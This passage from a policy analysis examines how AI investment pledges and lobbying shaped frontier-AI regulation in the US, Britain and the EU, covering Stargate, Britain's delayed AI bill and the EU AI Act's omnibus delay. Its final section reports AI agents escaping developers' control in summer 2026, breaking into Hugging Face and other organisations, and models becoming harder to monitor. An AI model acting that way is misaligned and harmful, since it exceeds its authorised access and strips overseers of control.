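| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
| More use of AI in government | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | No mention |
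| Government testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic | Yes, with no duty on companies to take part |
| Tighter enforcement of chip export controls | Anthropic | Yes |

The companies got much of what they asked for, but this doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind. Trump had offered faster permits and easier access to power in January, before any of them had submitted their requests. Anthropic also got much of what it wanted on testing and export controls, although it was asking for more government involvement. Pre-emption (a federal rule that blocks state laws on the same subject) would be a better test of influence because it went further than the administration was then willing to go on its own. Trump returned to it in a separate order that December.

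The plan does mention severe risks. Officials acknowledged that nobody fully understands how frontier models work and recommended research on understanding and controlling them. They wanted the government to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, to make it harder to build a dangerous virus.

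The plan contains promises of growth but no mention of human extinction, no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and no comparison of that growth with the risk of losing everything. This is more consistent with officials never weighing extinction risk than with their knowingly accepting it. They could have weighed it in private, but there is no public record of that.

### How much of US growth came from AI

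In 2025, economists began to argue that the American economy depended on AI spending. Estimates of how much growth came from this spending ranged from nearly all of it to none.

| Source | Period in 2025 | Share of US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard economist | First half | 92% | No |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | First nine months | 39% | No |
| MRB Partners, an investment research firm | First nine months | 20–25% | Yes |
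| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | Full year | Roughly zero | Yes |

Imports explain much of the gap. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips and servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but American GDP rises by only $40 million. An economist who looks at investment alone will count the full $100 million.

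Furman's 92% also covers only the first half of 2025, when the economy grew slowly, partly because businesses rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. The same AI spending makes up a larger share of growth when total growth is small.

Economists also have to decide what counts as AI. Furman counted all information-processing equipment and software, including office laptops and accounting programs. Trade statistics record how many servers enter the country but not what their buyers use them for, so anyone subtracting AI imports has to guess their size. MRB Partners and Hatzius both subtracted imports but reached different conclusions.

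None of these figures measures how much growth would disappear if AI investment stopped. Furman noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower and other industries would grow faster. But the estimates leave out the extra spending by people whose AI shares have gone up.

JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By late 2025 the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the index, and most of them were building AI or selling chips for it. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market crash like the one in 2000 could wipe out $20 trillion of American households' wealth.

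A president has good reason to fear such a crash, even if Hatzius is right that AI adds almost nothing to measured growth. Falling share prices reduce pension savings regardless of where the chips were made.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. She meant that the government would guarantee OpenAI's loans, so taxpayers would repay them if the company could not. Lenders would then charge less interest. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its revenue was around $20 billion a year.

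Friar withdrew the remark within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other kinds of help in a letter to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. The company requested that a 35% tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centres and the makers of their servers, and it suggested grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers. Trump's July order had already listed loan guarantees among the support data centres might receive. Two weeks after the dispute, the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island,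 whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

The White House therefore continued to support the AI industry but refused to promise to rescue any one company. As Sacks reasoned, OpenAI has little leverage if Google or Anthropic could replace it, but this argument fails if investors lose confidence in all three at once. On 24 November, Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and he warned that a reversal would risk a recession. Estimates that subtract imports are far lower.

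### What investment can explain

The timing is strong evidence that Stargate's money did not buy the repeal. Trump promised it in December 2023, before SoftBank had pledged anything, and Stargate's builders started work under Biden. Stargate could have influenced the order that offered help with land, permits and finance, because Trump signed it six months after the announcement. By then he knew what the companies wanted to build and that power was their main obstacle.

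Trump's recorded reasons for the repeal were free speech, innovation and technological leadership, but he said he was making things easy for data centres because other countries wanted the investment. Sacks's warning about a recession is the clearest sign that worry about losing investment was affecting AI policy in general. He issued it ten months after the repeal, so it can't explain that decision.

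Nobody has produced evidence that the partners agreed to build only if Trump repealed Biden's order. Son did say that the project depended on Trump's victory, but he said it beside Trump, who enjoys such praise, and the first buildings were already up. The order would hardly have been worth bargaining over, because sharing test results costs very little compared with a $500 billion construction plan.

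Biden dealt with the same companies as Trump and wanted the same data centres for much the same reasons, but he kept the reporting duty and made model evaluations a condition of using the land he offered. A president could therefore seek the investment without giving up oversight. Ideology and campaign promises better explain why Trump's policy differed from Biden's.

In 2026 Trump restored some oversight by signing an order that invites developers to show the government powerful new models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had repealed. The review is voluntary, and officials get up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an early draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Trump restored this oversight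 even though the companies were spending far more than in January 2025, but in a form that was unlikely to make any of them invest less.

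## Britain: from the Bletchley Park summit to investment deals

The British government warned of catastrophic AI risk earlier than most others, yet it still has no law on frontier AI. In November 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded an institute to test the most powerful models. Labour won the next election, in July 2024, on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies that build those models. By the end of November 2026 ministers had announced tens of billions of pounds of AI investment but had not published a bill to introduce those rules. The evidence of structural power is more direct here than in anything on record from California or Washington, because a Labour source told a newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

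### The Bletchley Park summit

Six days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech. He said humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because his government favoured innovation by default and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

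Sunak came fairly close to the official in Russell's satire, who hears the warning and says go ahead. But Sunak thought the worst outcomes unlikely. His reasons for going ahead were a general belief in innovation and a lack of knowledge, not a particular investment.

Leaders from 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the summit's declaration, according to UKTN's *World leaders sign the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the text does not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The signatories also gave accelerating investment as one reason why understanding the risks was urgent, so in 2023 governments could cite the money as grounds for more caution.

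Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a £100 million government taskforce. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but no law required them to. The institute could warn a company about a dangerous model but could not stop the company from releasing it.

### Labour's promise and the delays

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The planned bill would have required these companies to give their models to the institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. This would have made the voluntary arrangement from Bletchley a legal duty. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

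| Date | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech mentions legislation on the most powerful models but lists no bill |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promises a bill within a year |
| December 2024 | Ministers miss their target of publishing it before Christmas |
| February 2025 | Labour sources say it will not appear before the summer |
| June 2025 | Kyle puts it off by at least another year and plans a wider bill |
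| January 2026 | The government declines to give a timetable |
| July 2026 | A minister in the House of Lords, asked about AI legislation, points to a bill on regulation for growth |
| October 2026 | The AI minister says he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |

A dispute over copyright partly caused the June 2025 delay. Musicians, writers and many members of the Lords were fighting a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, and Kyle wanted the wider bill to deal with copyright too.

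By 2026 ministers had stopped giving dates for legislation. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, wrote in January that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the July exchange, the minister said the growth bill would help Britain to "seize the opportunities brought by AI" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

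### What investors promised and built

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which contained 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. The government said the plan would help make Britain "the number one place for AI firms to invest" and promised to increase public computing capacity twentyfold. Kyle told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* that the wish to grow the economy and rebuild public services shaped the government's approach to AI.

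One of the plan's main tools was the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government helps data-centre builders get electricity and planning permission. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) gives investment, innovation and skilled jobs as the reasons for creating the zones.

The largest set of pledges came in September 2025, when Trump made a state visit and the two governments signed a technology agreement. American companies promised £31 billion alongside it. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of this over four years, about half of it to run its British operations. That leaves at most about £20 billion for capital expenditure, and probably less, because Google's £5 billion also covered research and engineering.

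| Announced | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CoreWeave, an American cloud company: £1bn, described as bringing two new data centres | It built no new data centres |
| January 2025 | Nscale, a British data-centre company: $2.5bn over three years, with a large site at Loughton, Essex, by 2026 | The site was still a scaffolding yard in early 2026 |
| September 2025 | Google: £5bn over two years | Google opened a data centre in Hertfordshire that week, but had announced it in January 2024 |
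| September 2025 | OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia: Stargate UK, a British version of OpenAI's American project | OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation |
| January 2026 | CoreWeave and DataVita, a Scottish data-centre company: £8.2bn site in Lanarkshire | The site will need the electricity grid, though its backers had promised on-site renewable power |

Much of this comes from a Guardian investigation in early 2026, which found that the drive for AI investment was "riddled" with "phantom investments", as the trade publication Capacity reported. The Loughton site was part of Nscale's pledge in January 2025, and Microsoft then included a supercomputer there in its own pledge that September, so adding the two pledges together may count some of the same money twice.

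Nscale and CoreWeave said they would spend much of their money on Nvidia chips, according to Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*. The companies would put the chips in British data centres and rent them out, partly to American technology companies. Because Britain imports the chips, buying them adds far less to British GDP than the headline sums suggest.

The government doesn't seem to have checked the pledges closely. It said in a January 2025 press release that Nscale had signed a contract to build at Loughton, but did not answer when the Guardian asked about that contract. AInauten's *What are Britain's AI growth zones* reports that the government now acknowledges the Lanarkshire site will connect to the grid. Ministers may have valued the announcements for their own sake, or they may have trusted the companies.

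In December 2025 the US suspended the technology agreement over trade disputes, including one about food standards. The company pledges were separate, so the suspension did not cancel them.

### Washington, investors and the missing bill

The best evidence of a link between the bill and investment is a February 2025 report in The Guardian, which drew on three Labour sources. It said ministers had delayed the bill as they sought to align themselves with the Trump administration. One source said the government was reluctant to take action that could make Britain less attractive to AI firms. This fits Lindblom's argument, because no company had to threaten anything.

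However, the report gives two motives that are hard to separate. A minister could want to please Trump for reasons unrelated to AI investment. Britain was trying to avoid American tariffs at the time, and it relies on the US for much of its defence. Two weeks earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that the chair of a Commons committee then asked the science minister whether the missing bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Musk, which was a reasonable question but isn't evidence that it was.

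The bill may also have been easy to put off because so little of it had been worked out. Computing reported a senior Labour source as saying there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Officials who can't agree on what a law should contain may welcome a diplomatic reason to delay it.

In public, ministers give different reasons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote in February that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, such as a hospital or bank, and that the institute covered the security risks of frontier AI. This argument makes sense for an AI that screens job applicants, because an employment regulator can act against the employer, but less sense for a model that might be dangerous before anyone outside its developer has used it.

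The Treasury has also used investment as an argument for safety. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that its security spending "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". Officials who believe this need not see every safety measure as a threat to growth, though a binding law, unlike a grant to a laboratory, might cost AI companies money.

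### The institute survives under a new name

In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on crime and national security, including weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the change would help unleash AI and grow the economy. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Computing's opinion column *IT Essentials* interpreted the new name as a move away from safety.

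The institute's work doesn't support this, at least for severe risks. It kept testing frontier models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks the best models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update*. The October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

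Officials pay experts to study the danger and publish the findings, which suggests they give it at least some thought. But the sums are modest. According to Downing Street, the Budget provides an extra £500 million for cyber defences, testing frontier AI and protecting public services. Even if the government spent all of it in one year, that would be about 0.02% of British GDP. In about two-thirds of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on safety was at least 1% of GDP.

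The institute's weakness became obvious in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute confirmed in a letter that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, it had resumed testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could require companies to share models before selling them in Britain, but using it against the wishes of the White House would be harder.

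### Autumn 2026

Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in 2026, has spoken about AI risk more urgently than his predecessor. His government is open to some legislation. Narayan, by then AI minister, had hinted at a law to stop the sale of important British AI companies abroad, according to the law firm TLT (2026). But on 8 September the government declined to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence. It said this was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

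Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both houses of Parliament. Six days later it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. Most of the committee's concerns are about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. But it also proposes prohibiting the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with details to follow a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

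Narayan responded to this pressure by telling an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue over training on unlicensed work, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. The government is working hard to remove the other obstacle through AI Growth Zones, which are meant to get data centres built.

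About a week later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that he had announced no new powers, duties or timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

#### The cyber bill

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment about AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. Descriptions of the amendment differ widely.

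Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the powers would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, says in *Cyber security* that the powers let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller also reports that a minister, when asked for an example of such an incident, said he might have to provide one in writing.

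The government says it wants to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, which is closer to Miller's version. But Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also plans secondary legislation, so the practical reach of the powers will depend on rules ministers have yet to write. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko separately proposed giving the institute statutory powers.

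#### MPs ask for more and Burnham looks abroad

On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for a law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any power to halt a dangerous model. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee argues that regulation would help growth because people and businesses will adopt AI more readily if they trust it.

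The committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, which would make the economy up to £400 billion larger by the end. In Jones's single-bet model, with the same assumptions as for the American growth forecasts, gains of that size would justify an extinction risk of about 0.7–1.9%, well below either median estimate in Grace's survey.

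But Britain cannot remove most of that risk alone, because American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models. This may be why Burnham has concentrated on an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. He promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the plan and includes a request for companies to cooperate with the institute. It mentions the cyber bill but no bill on frontier AI.

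### Did investment stop the bill?

The timing reveals little about whether the pledges delayed the bill, because pledges came before and after every delay. American companies had promised £6.3 billion for British data centres in October 2024, two months before ministers missed their first deadline. The £31 billion pledge came after the longest postponement, so it cannot have caused that delay. The bill also didn't return when the US suspended the technology agreement and OpenAI paused Stargate UK, although ministers may then have been keener than ever to reassure investors.

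Britain provides stronger recorded evidence of a government's reasons than California or the US federal government does. One anonymous source inside the governing party said ministers feared making the country less attractive to AI firms, but no published minute or letter confirms this. The same report also gives Trump's wishes as a reason, and another source said there was hardly a bill to delay.

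The terms of the deals contain no evidence of a bargain over the bill. The technology agreement with the US committed both countries to "pro-innovation" AI policies, which a minister could read as a warning against strict laws. It also committed them to having their AI testing bodies work together. OpenAI cited regulation when it paused Stargate UK, but ministers had first delayed the bill more than a year earlier.

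Two comparisons weaken the case that investment is the main cause. Sunak refused to legislate in 2023, before the big investment pledges, and gave reasons that a Labour minister could repeat today. California signed SB 53 in the same month as Britain's £31 billion deal, though it had far more AI business at stake. But California already had its companies, while Britain was still trying to attract them, and companies have the most leverage before they build.

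Britain could lose access to AI models as well as data centres. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US. British businesses and cyber defenders rely on such models, and the White House showed in September that it could interrupt the institute's access to them. A British government would therefore have reason to be cautious with Washington even if every investment pledge fell through.

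## The European Union: investment plans and the delay of the AI Act

The European Union has the kind of binding law on frontier AI that Britain keeps postponing. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The EU has sought AI investment about as eagerly as Britain has, and in July 2026 it postponed a large part of the Act, though that part has little to do with extinction risk.

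### What the Act requires

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for uses of AI. All developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, secure it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

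High-risk uses of AI are those that could seriously affect someone's life, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or controlling a medical device. Companies that make systems for these uses must manage the risks, check the data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains how the dates have changed.

| | Most powerful models | High-risk uses |
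|---|---|---|
| Typical company affected | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | A maker of hiring software or medical devices |
| Typical harm | Cyberattack, loss of control | Discrimination, injury |
| Original start of duties | August 2025 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Current start of duties | Unchanged | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### France, Germany and Mistral in 2023

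The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft focused on uses of AI. After ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament wanted rules for the underlying models too. By October 2023, negotiators were considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most capable models.

France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of these models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. This account comes from *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group highly critical of large technology companies.

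France hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded that May, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Mistral had 18 employees and had raised €105 million. Cédric O, the former digital minister who became an adviser to the company, said the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Social Europe reports that he ran Mistral's relations with the EU and that President Emmanuel Macron was known to listen to him. He also helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the rules would leave Europe less productive than America. Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, and the German economy minister said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

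The sums were tiny compared with American spending, so France had little investment to protect and was hoping to build an industry it did not yet have. Such hopes can still give companies structural power, but France would have taken the same position out of national pride and a wish to depend less on American technology.

Mistral was also less independent than its supporters suggested. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The two companies announced their deal in February 2024, a few weeks after EU governments approved the Act's final text.

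Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" towards weaker rules. The two companies may have helped to remove compulsory audits, which are not in the final Act. But France and Germany did not get the self-regulation they had asked for, because the compromise of December 2023 made the duties for the most powerful models legally binding. Those duties will also apply to Mistral if it builds such a model.

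### Lobbying in Brussels

Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Dutch organisation SOMO, supply most of the available figures on lobbying.

| What they counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry's yearly EU lobbying budgets | €97 million in 2021, €113 million two years later | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 | Over €35 million | SOMO |
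| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 | 84 of 97 with industry | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Members of Parliament's meetings on AI in 2023 | 185 of 277 with industry | Corporate Europe Observatory |

The budgets cover all EU technology policy. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, large technology companies are now the biggest corporate lobby in the EU, ahead of finance, energy and chemicals. The meeting counts for 2023 were made before the year ended, and the Observatory later put the corporate share of the Commission's meetings that year at 78%, down from 87% in the first count. Either share is high, but companies facing a new law have good reason to request meetings, and the numbers don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

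Documents that the Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that during the final negotiations Microsoft asked governments to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. Microsoft also responded to the plan for separate tiers of models in a paper dated four days before the press reported the plan, so someone had probably told the company about confidential talks.

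The US government helped the companies. In August 2023 Joe Biden's administration suggested that outside experts who checked models only needed to be "sufficiently" independent. American pressure on the Act therefore began well before Donald Trump returned to office and concerned frontier models from the start.

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the most explicit threat, saying in 2023 that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He soon withdrew the threat, and OpenAI still operates there under the final law. Leaving would have meant giving up a market of about 450 million people.

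### The Paris summit and the money

The Paris AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, put less emphasis on safety than the Bletchley summit had. The day before it opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years. Most of the money was to come from abroad, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. Macron compared the total with Stargate, and the two promises were about the same size relative to population.

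On the second day of the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The EU would contribute €50 billion of this to top up pledges from more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, according to Fortune (2025). The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a new €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training complex models. The fund was meant to pay for the first four or five, according to Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

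The British and American governments mainly tried to attract private builders, but under InvestAI the European Commission also promised public money to build the infrastructure for frontier models. An authority that both pays for such models and regulates them has its own reason to want the industry to succeed. But InvestAI's €200 billion, spread over several years, is far less than the four big American spenders plan for 2026 alone.

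#### The withdrawn liability proposal

In the same week as the summit, the Commission said it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's behavior unless the company proved otherwise.

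Vice President Vance had just attacked European regulation in Paris, so many people suspected that the Commission was giving in to him. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied it and said the EU wanted to cut bureaucracy and become more competitive. The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the national governments, and the proposal had indeed made little progress in more than two years.

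Virkkunen's explanation is better evidence of money's influence than her critics' explanation. She described the withdrawal as part of an effort to help business, but not as a condition of anyone's pledge. Potential victims lost some protection but not all, because a separate EU law that extends product liability to software takes effect in December 2026.

### How the delay came about

Pressure to loosen EU rules had been growing since September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness. He wrote that Europe needed €750–800 billion of extra investment every year and that its technology rules held back innovation. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk stage until people understood its drawbacks better, but he did not ask for the duties on the most powerful models to stop.

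In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. They said the pause would send investors a strong signal. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group whose members' pledges had made up most of InvestAI.

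This is the closest link in Europe between promised money and a request to change the law. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule four weeks later.

By then, however, the European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that support the high-risk rules. Companies usually comply with EU product law by following such standards, which explain in detail how to meet a general requirement. For example, the Act says that a high-risk system must be accurate, but a maker of hiring software needs to know how to measure accuracy and what to record. Many countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Virkkunen had said in June, before the companies' letter, that she would not rule out a postponement if the standards were late.

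In October von der Leyen, who had previously spoken of simplifying rules, openly called for deregulation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trinity research warns of Big AI’s threat to rule of law* (2026). On 19 November the European Commission made its formal proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Officials wrote in the proposal that the missing standards and authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs for businesses".

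The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start soon after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the national governments removed the link to the standards and made those the fixed start dates. This gives companies certainty, but they also keep the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. The text published by the Council of the EU gives two reasons for the delay in its recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose: standards were late, and so were the authorities that had to be set up.

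Late standards cannot explain every change in the omnibus. It also moved industrial machinery out of the full high-risk regime, because two sets of product rules might overlap. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is weak evidence for that, though Germany's large machinery industry gives it an interest in the change.

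Some people who wanted looser rules were disappointed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because the EU mainly gave itself more time. From December 2026, the omnibus even bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Enforcement against frontier developers

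On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be $600 million, based on its late-2025 revenue of $20 billion a year. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also have a model removed from the European market, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks.

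Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models are expected to use outside evaluators in many cases, which restores some of the independent checking dropped from the Act in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta refused to sign, though Meta must still comply with the law.

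The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and says that more than 30 companies received questions about their training data. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release.

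The first real test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three other organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin had not verified the report.

In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models are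 becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes models still in testing. A Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but says that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission could also argue that the escapes show the developers failed to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a model capable of escaping human control might do so before its developer sells it.

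By 4 December the Commission was planning to start formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. In its first four months, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not announced a fine or ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

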